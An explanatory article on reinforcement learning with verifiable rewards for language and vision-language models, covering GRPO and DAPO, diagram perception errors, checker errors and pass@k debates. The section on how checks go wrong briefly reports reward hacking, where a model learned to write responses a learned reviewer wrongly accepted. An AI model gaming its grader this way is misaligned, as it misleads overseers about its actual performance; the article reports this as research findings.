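# Reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models and its limits on tasks that depend on perception

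## How a model answers a question about an image

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. RLVR brought large gains in mathematics and other reasoning in text, and since 2025 researchers have also applied it widely to models that take images. The model has to perceive an image correctly before it can reason about it. Some questions also depend on a fact that neither the image nor the wording supplies, but the program usually checks only the final answer.

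### The language model and its training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the sequence so far. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities.

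Current models usually answer a hard question by first writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call the chain of thought. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so a correct intermediate result makes the later steps easier, but errors also carry over into them.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text and acquires most of its factual knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses, often ones with long chains of thought. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, which are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, went through all three phases. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) also describes a step before reinforcement learning in which the models learned from stronger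 "teacher" models.

### From pixels to an answer

In a simple geometry problem, a diagram shows a triangle ABC with a right angle at C. The number 6 is next to side AC, the number 10 is next to the slanted side AB, and BC has no number. The task is to find the perimeter. By the Pythagorean theorem, BC is √(10² − 6²) = 8, so the perimeter is 6 + 8 + 10 = 24.

A vision-language model handles this with three parts: a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network between them that most researchers call the projector. Many experiments on RLVR with images start from Qwen2.5-VL, whose design the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) sets out in detail. If the diagram measures 560 by 560 pixels, the 7-billion-parameter version processes it like this:

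1. The model cuts the image into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 40 rows of 40, or 1,600 patches. The printed "10" probably lies across two or three of them.
2. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,280 numbers, and revises these vectors over 32 layers by mixing in information from other patches. In 28 of the layers a patch exchanges information only within a window of 8 by 8 patches. Four layers connect the whole image. A long side of the triangle crosses several windows, so relating one end of it to the other depends on those four.
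3. The projector takes neighbouring patches in groups of four, joins their vectors, and maps each group to a single vector of the length that the language model uses for words. The result is 400 visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.
4. The visual tokens enter the language model's input together with the tokens of the question.
5. The language model writes its chain of thought and its answer, token by token.

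Other models balance detail and computation differently. Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each token covers 56 by 56 pixels, four times the area covered by a Qwen2.5-VL token. Qwen3-VL still merges patches in groups of four, but it also feeds vectors from three depths of the vision encoder into the first three layers of the language model to give low-level detail a more direct route.

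The parts are also trained separately before they are trained together. Qwen3-VL's language model learned from text before it received any images. Its developers then trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, before training all three parts together on about two trillion more. A language model therefore processes a diagram with strong biases, learned from text, about what geometry problems tend to look like.

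### Perception and reasoning

Suppose the model reads the 10 as the length of BC. It writes that the two short sides are 6 and 10, computes the third as √(6² + 10²) ≈ 11.7, and gives the perimeter as about 27.7. The algebra is correct, and the only mistake is a wrong statement about what the image shows, which is a perception error.

Now suppose the model reads the diagram correctly but adds the squares when it should subtract them. It gets BC ≈ 11.7 and again a perimeter of about 27.7. This time the error is in the reasoning. Because both errors lead to the same final answer, telling them apart requires reading the chain of thought or changing the input.

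Mistakes like the first one are common. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, classified 200 wrong answers by hand and attributed most of them to perception. In one, the model assigned the unknown x to the wrong side of a figure. Kang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CVIF*, describe a similar error in which a model recognises the label "43°" and the corner B where it stands, but not which two of the three lines meeting there enclose the angle. They trace such errors to attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the others. In the deeper layers, attention concentrates on letters and numbers and gives little weight to the thin lines that give them their meaning. The model then defaults to the conventional reading, angle ABC.

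Where perception ends is partly a matter of definition. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary between identifying what a diagram contains and deriving something from it. But they also count a wrong account of the physical principles in a diagram as a perception error. This is too broad, because a model that correctly identifies a pulley and then misstates the law governing it lacks knowledge of physics. Wang and colleagues use the narrower sense, a wrong interpretation of the visual content, and list errors of inference and calculation separately. The triangle is a clear case under either definition.

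A cleaner test replaces the image with words. Jaiswal and colleagues gave five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open ones, 300 school geometry problems from the Geometry3K collection. Average accuracy was 13.1% with the question alone, 46.9% with the diagram, and 73.2% with a human-written description in place of the diagram. A model that fails with the diagram but succeeds with the description can do the mathematics. *From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same substitution on individual questions to identify those a model gets wrong because of its perception.

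The size of the gap depends heavily on the problem and the model. On Olympiad-level geometry, the description made almost no difference (32.1% against 32.4%), presumably because the mathematics was the obstacle. Across the two geometry sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only two points from the description, while three of the four open models gained between 17 and 21. The description is a slightly unfair substitute for the image, since its writer has already decided which lines and labels matter.

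### Details that are missing and details that go unused

The model can assign the 10 to the wrong side for two reasons. The visual tokens may not carry the information that it belongs to AB, or they may carry it and the language model writes BC anyway. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the first a "perceptual" failure and the second an "extraction" failure. These names can mislead, because both failures produce a false statement about the image and are therefore perception errors.

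Researchers tell them apart with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to predict one detail. If a probe can predict from the visual tokens which side has the 10, that information reached those tokens.

Some information is lost along the way. Shrinking the diagram far enough merges the digits with the lines around them, and no later step can recover the digits. The projector can also lose information. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compared which images were each other's nearest neighbours before and after projection, and found that 40 to 60% of the neighbours changed. It also attempted to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the projected ones. Models tended to answer poorly when the reconstruction was poor in parts of the image.

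For simple shapes and diagrams, though, more of the evidence suggests that models fail to use visual information they already have. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) trained probes for elementary tasks with circles and line charts. The probes succeeded both before and after the projector, while the full models did poorly. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) also identifies the bottleneck as the language model's ability to interpret the encoder's output.

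In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) traced the information further, using drawings of five nodes joined by arrows. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly identified which way an arrow pointed 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Inside the vision encoder, probes on single vectors also did little better than chance on questions about arrows. They did much better inside the language model, at the words of the question that name the two nodes. The language model had apparently gathered the relevant information in a sensible place, but it still answered almost at random. *Sophon* (2026) reports the same pattern for spatial puzzles, where the answer can be recovered right up to the position where the model has to produce it, but the output stays at chance.

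A probe is trained on labelled examples of the detail in question, so its success shows that the detail is recoverable, but the language model may still have no way to recover it. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the image that each question was about. On a set of 83 samples, probes on the vision encoders of six models could distinguish blurred from clean images 72 to 79% of the time, yet the models' top choice of token changed on only 2 to 11% of samples. However, Zhang had selected the samples because one model's output barely changed on them, and detecting a blur is easier than retaining the detail that the blur removed. Kang and colleagues improved the reading of geometry diagrams by about eight points without any training, by steering attention towards the corners of the figure. This also suggests that the models had unused information, although a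 separate detector supplied the corners' locations.

The two faults need different repairs. If the visual tokens lack a detail, the model needs a sharper image, a better encoder or projector, or a second look at an enlarged crop. If the tokens contain the detail but the language model doesn't use it, training the language model on those tokens may be enough. *Sophon* offers some support for this, since fine-tuning can remove the bottleneck on its puzzles while barely changing probe accuracy in the vision encoder. RLVR can also reinforce correct readings that the model produces in some of its attempts. But when the tokens lack the detail, correct readings are lucky guesses, and reinforcing them on one diagram teaches the model little about the next, unless training also updates the encoder, as many runs do. Cho, Park and Park (2026) point out in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* that such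 training may penalize the encoder for a mistake the language model made.

### The same split for facts

Factual errors divide in much the same way. A model may never have stored a fact in its weights, or it may have stored the fact but fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name and had it supply the name. To test recall, they asked plain questions in different wordings and in both directions, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

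GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both from 2025, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without a chain of thought. The scoring widens that gap somewhat, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The distinction still matters in practice. Later training might improve poor recall, but a fact that was never stored requires more or better pretraining, or giving the model a document that contains it.

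A model can get a question about a photograph wrong because it misidentifies the subject or because it fails to recall a fact about it. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. One model mistakes the Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City and so places it in Beijing. Another recognises a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, but assigns it to the east coast of North America. To separate such cases, the researchers first test whether the model confirms the correct name and rejects three wrong ones. If it does but its original answer was wrong, they ask the question again with the name stated. They class the fact as "unrecallable" if the model now answers correctly, and as "unknown" if it doesn't. The model may still have stored some of the "unknown" facts, because they might well surface in the passage-completion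 test that Calderon and colleagues use.

In a trial with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, Vo and colleagues predicted the type of failure and chose help to match: a repaired image, the name of the thing shown, a reworded question, or a text containing the needed fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Much of that help gave the model what it lacked, so the gain is better evidence of the value of a correct diagnosis than of what training could achieve.

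### What a reward for the answer leaves open

An answer-only reward, the usual kind in RLVR, depends on the final answer and perhaps its format. In the triangle problem, a model could place the 10 correctly but assign the 6 to BC instead of AC. It would then compute AC as 8, add up the sides and get 24. Because that answer is correct, the model would receive the full reward despite misreading the diagram. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a real case in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B refers to a right triangle that does not exist in the diagram but still reaches the correct answer. After RLVR, the model still gets that problem right but mentions a line that does not exist.

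Over thousands of problems, rewarding correct answers should still favor reading the image accurately and recalling the right facts, because both make a correct answer more likely. Only experiments can show which errors in these steps before the reasoning this indirect pressure can affect, and whether it is strong enough to correct them.

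## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

RLVR repeats a short loop thousands of times. For the triangle problem, whose answer is 24, one training step goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the question. They differ because software draws each token at random.
2. A checker extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the stored answer. A match usually earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
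3. The training algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than the rest of its group.
4. An optimizer changes the model's weights slightly. Tokens from better-than-average responses become more likely, and tokens from worse-than-average responses become less likely.

In practice, each training step covers many questions. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, with 16 responses to each, for 10,400 steps. During this process, the model learns only from its own attempts, not from worked solutions.

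### From rewards to advantages

Most of this research uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a group of G responses with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 2 of 8 responses to the triangle problem end in 24. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Because the advantages depend only on how rewards compare within the group, a reward of −1 instead of 0 for wrong answers would produce the same advantages.

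GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. Suppose one of the two correct responses reads the diagram correctly and the other assigns the 6 to BC, which also leads to 24. The false statement about BC gets +1.73, the same as the correct arithmetic around it. One of the six wrong responses may read every label correctly and then add the squares instead of subtracting them, so its accurate reading gets −0.58. Over many questions these misplaced credits partly cancel, but no single update separates accurate readings from false ones. If training also covers the vision encoder, the same advantage is used to update the encoder, which is why Cho and colleagues, among others, have proposed separate credit for perception.

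In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, DeepSeek's researchers also tried rewarding each reasoning step, but that required a second model to judge the steps.

### The update

The optimizer adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β Dᵢₜ }

- G is the number of responses in the group, and Lᵢ is the number of tokens in response i. The two sums (Σ) run over the responses i and over the tokens t of each response, so the formula averages first within a response and then across the group.
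- ρᵢₜ is a ratio: the probability that the current model gives to token t of response i, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the response.
- Aᵢ is the advantage.
- clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is the same ratio, held between two limits. With the common setting ε = 0.2, they are 0.8 and 1.2.
- Dᵢₜ measures how far the current model has drifted from a reference model, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

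If a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability increases J until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the clipped term is the smaller of the two, so raising the probability further does not increase J. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases J until the ratio falls to 0.8. These limits matter because the optimizer often makes several updates from one batch of responses, and the later updates use responses that a slightly older version of the model wrote. R1-Zero's training made 16 updates per batch, but the original DeepSeekMath run made only one, so its ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

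The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before training or from an earlier point in training. If q is the probability that the reference model gives a token divided by the probability that the current model gives it, then D = q − ln q − 1. This is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. For a token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, D is about 0.64. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04, which makes the penalty on that token about 0.025. R1-Zero's training used 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.0006, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty can steady training, but at settings like these it does little to keep the model near its starting point.

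### Groups that teach nothing

When all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then affects the model's update only through the drift penalty.

If each response has a probability p of being correct, all G are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, therefore give the chance of a mixed group as

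1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For G = 5, this chance is 0.94 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.01. Larger groups help when successes are rare. With 64 responses, the chance at p = 0.01 rises to 0.47. At p = 0, the chance is 0 for any group size. If a model assigns the 10 to BC in every attempt and never reaches 24, the checker rewards none of its attempts.

A group can also be mixed because the model is guessing, even if it never sees correctly. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives p = 0.25, and a group of five is mixed 76% of the time. The update then reinforces whatever accompanied the lucky guesses.

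Many recipes combine the answer reward with a format reward, for example for enclosing the final answer in specified markers. The format reward makes the answer easier to extract, but it also lets a group of responses with no correct answers change the model. Ye and colleagues give half the reward for correctness and half for format. If all five answers are wrong and four have the right format, those four get an advantage of +0.5 and the fifth gets −2. Training then makes the four wrong answers more likely, along with their format.

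They measured how often this happens while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find points in coordinate plots. At the first step, 58 to 67% of the groups were mixed. In control runs with blank images, 95 to 100% of the groups contained only wrong responses, but 61 to 64% produced nonzero advantages because some responses broke the format. Within 30 steps almost every response followed the format, so these updates had nearly disappeared.

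Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or wrong. A single success among eight answers gets an advantage of +2.65, while each success gets only +1 when four of the eight are correct. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a bias in how GRPO weights questions and removes the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, the weight on a small improvement at success rate p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which equals 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. The extra weight on hard questions is useful when the rare success comes from sound reasoning, but it also reinforces lucky guesses more strongly.

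### From DeepSeekMath to R1-Zero

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 as a more efficient form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older, widely used algorithm. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to predict rewards, and compares each response's reward with the prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a prediction, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need.

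The first GRPO run took its rewards from a learned reward model, a network that estimates how good a solution is, so it was not RLVR. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3*, which the Allen Institute for AI published in November 2024. *Tulu 3* replaces the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and trains with PPO. It presents this method as a simplification of earlier ones. Of the roughly 30,000 prompts, half were mathematics problems and half were instructions with constraints that a program can test. The first gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K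 and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K and gained less than a point on MATH.

Much larger gains came in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from its 671-billion-parameter pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only correct answers and the required format, with equal weight. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are all whole numbers, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. During training, the model's responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Researchers still dispute whether such training creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

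R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added example responses, further rounds of training, and a reward for keeping to one language.

### What DAPO changed

Other groups had trouble reproducing these results. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University describe their attempt in *DAPO* (2025), published in March of that year. Plain GRPO brought the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to only 30% on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had reported 47% with a model of the same family and size. They then made five changes, one on top of another:

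| Training recipe | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + penalize excessive length gradually | 41% |
| + weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| + train only on mixed groups | 50% |

The final recipe passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. Because each change was added on top of the previous ones, its apparent contribution depends partly on the order in which they were added.

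The two changes concerning length address an error in the reward. A response that is cut off at the length limit before reaching its answer counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. The first change leaves such responses out of the update. The second adds a penalty that grows over the last 4,096 tokens before a limit of 20,480.

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, and leaves the lower one at 0.8, to keep responses varied. With an upper limit of 1.2 (ε = 0.2), a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to certainty. Common tokens therefore come to dominate rare ones, until the responses in some groups are nearly identical.

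Weighting tokens equally removes another imbalance. Because GRPO averages within each response first, a token in a 10,000-token response has a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. A long wrong answer is therefore penalized little per token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this may partly explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer, so their length is weak evidence of deeper reasoning.

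The last change, dynamic sampling, brought the biggest gain in the table. The system discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with both. This makes better use of each update, but it cannot help with a question that the model never gets right. DAPO also drops the drift penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point.

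Later recipes combine these techniques. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the mixed groups, the higher clipping limit and the equal token weights, and omits the division by the standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) retains GRPO, with a corrected drift penalty and a filter that removes low-scoring responses once the current model differs too much from the version that generated them.

On image questions, DAPO has no consistent advantage over GRPO. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL with both and averaged the results over several benchmarks. DAPO scored higher at 3 billion parameters (52.4% against 47.9%) but lower at 7 billion (55.0% against 58.8%), where the DAPO run collapsed late in training. Cho and colleagues found that the two differed by no more than a tenth of a point at either size.

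### What a program can check

RLVR suits tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with automated tests, formal proofs, factual questions with answers in a database, and games with a clear winner. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds image tasks such as reading text, counting objects, and grounding. Answers to these image tasks describe the image, so checking them tests perception fairly directly, whereas the answer to a geometry problem also depends on the model's reasoning after it has read the diagram.

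Many useful tasks have no single correct answer, so researchers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model judges one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that rubrics extend this kind of training to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the judge. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), researchers at the AI company Cohere tested checklists, which raised scores on an instruction-following benchmark by up to 11.1 points. But partial credit can reward incomplete responses, and when the model graded its own work, it became too lenient unless the researchers stabilized the training.

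### How checks go wrong

A checker can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly produce false negatives. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular ones in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, for instance when a response gave 90° and the stored answer was 0.5π. The programs also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

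The DAPO team avoided much of this by rewriting its questions so that every answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the team changed the question so that the answer was a + b + c.

Huang and colleagues tried a second remedy, in which a small language model reviewed every answer that the rule-based checker rejected. In training runs with Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, against 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone. They then fine-tuned a reviewer of the same size, which was more accurate on a fixed set of answers. Accuracy with this reviewer peaked at only 55.6%, because the model being trained learned to write responses that the reviewer wrongly accepted. DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models in R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it feared this problem, known as reward hacking.

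Unit tests for code more often err in the other direction, because a wrong program can pass if the tests cover too few cases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looks for such gaps before training starts. Even a formal proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out.

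A review of 58 studies concludes that the kind of reward error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one cited experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains this with a quantity equal to 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. As long as it is above zero, correct answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, and at 40% reversals it is 0.2. This tolerance varies by model, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

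Checker errors that follow a pattern can be far worse than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes checkers that accept wrong answers sharing an easily learned feature. Training reinforces the feature, and if it conflicts with solving the task, the model can lose abilities it had before. Gupta and Joshi report an arithmetic experiment in which a flaw of this kind left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

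Gupta and Joshi also note that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. By that standard, the answer of 24 from the misread triangle is a systematic false positive, because moving the 6 from AC to BC never changes the perimeter.

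## What the training adds to reasoning in text

R1-Zero's large gain on AIME has two possible explanations. Training may have taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or the model may have already solved most of the problems occasionally and now solves them nearly every time.

### Solving a problem at least once

Single-attempt accuracy cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so researchers use pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

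Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt. But the base model is ahead from k = 8 attempts on, because the trained model has almost stopped solving the second problem.

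A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still be able to solve it, since its true success rate could be as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. Lucky guesses also inflate pass@k when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A high pass@k in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless someone also reads the chains of thought.

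### The case that training only improves reliability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared released RLVR models with their base models. The mathematics models came mainly from SimpleRL-Zoo, which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH problems. The study drew 128 or 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks. The trained models led when k, the number of answers allowed per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Code models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on geometry diagrams.

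They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others and on the 500-problem subset of MATH:

| GRPO steps | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@256 | MATH subset, pass@1 | MATH subset, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

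In this run, at least, most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The later steps added little to pass@1 and caused most of the drop in pass@256.

Yue and colleagues then compared which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved just one that its base model did not. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could plausibly have written them. That test is the weakest part of the argument because it covered only two problems.

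To rule out lucky guesses, they removed multiple-choice questions from the visual tests and read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid chain for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Their standard was somewhat generous, since one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct contains two addition errors that cancel (1,924 instead of 2,024, and 805 instead of 905). Luck is less likely to explain the coding results, because programs that must pass unit tests are much harder to get right by chance.

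Distillation, which is fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. The teacher's responses can contain steps that the student would never sample. But the comparison used released models, which differ in training data as well as method.

### How solid are the crossings?

Chen Yang and Shan Yang separately re-examined this evidence in autumn 2026. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang tested the four SimpleRL-Zoo models on 1,000 problems. All four curves crossed, but three of the crossings could have been chance, and the fourth barely passed the test. This weakens the original evidence but doesn't refute it, because the problems and token limits were not the same, and confirming a difference of about two points can take thousands of problems.

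Token limits can also create or hide a crossing, because a response cut off at the limit counts as wrong. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one 1.5-billion-parameter base model was cut off on 31% of its responses, and its trained version on 12%. Chen Yang therefore repeated the comparison at about 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems that were new to the models. Two trained 1.5-billion-parameter models gained 8 and 11 points at pass@1 and lost about 2 points at pass@128, and both crossings were statistically sound. One of these models was ProRL, which its developers had presented as evidence that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss.

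The losses came from a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Hard problems became easier on average, but on 2 to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, split the gains of 20 trained models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, into gains from finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts. Most of the change came from finishing when tokens were scarce, and from being right more often when they were plentiful. Newly solved problems, minus those that only the base model solved, never added more than 2.1 points. Of 144 physics problems that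 only a trained model solved, 3.5% were confirmed when Shan Yang resampled or read the answers. The method may miss some new ability, because it counts a problem as unsolved only if the base model finishes all eight attempts, which excludes some of the longest problems.

### Gains from random rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out what a model can already do, even a poor reward might have some of the same effect. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on the MATH subset.

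| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved when only wrong answers earned a reward. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse when they were rewarded at random or for wrong answers.

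Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a tendency that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. It wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Those solutions were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 96%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its solutions but was more accurate without it, and nearly all of its improvement came from problems where it stopped writing code.

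Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping in GRPO, which lets the probabilities of common tokens rise more than those of rare ones. Gupta and Joshi describe two rival explanations. One is that the clipping effect is too small to explain the result and that stronger models suffer less from random rewards. The other is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem in the MATH subset, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

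Memorized tests cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and snapshots of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training. They trained two snapshots on identical responses with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs, the later snapshot gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, though results varied widely between runs. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with strings of random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Random tokens cannot teach arithmetic, so the model must have had the ability already.

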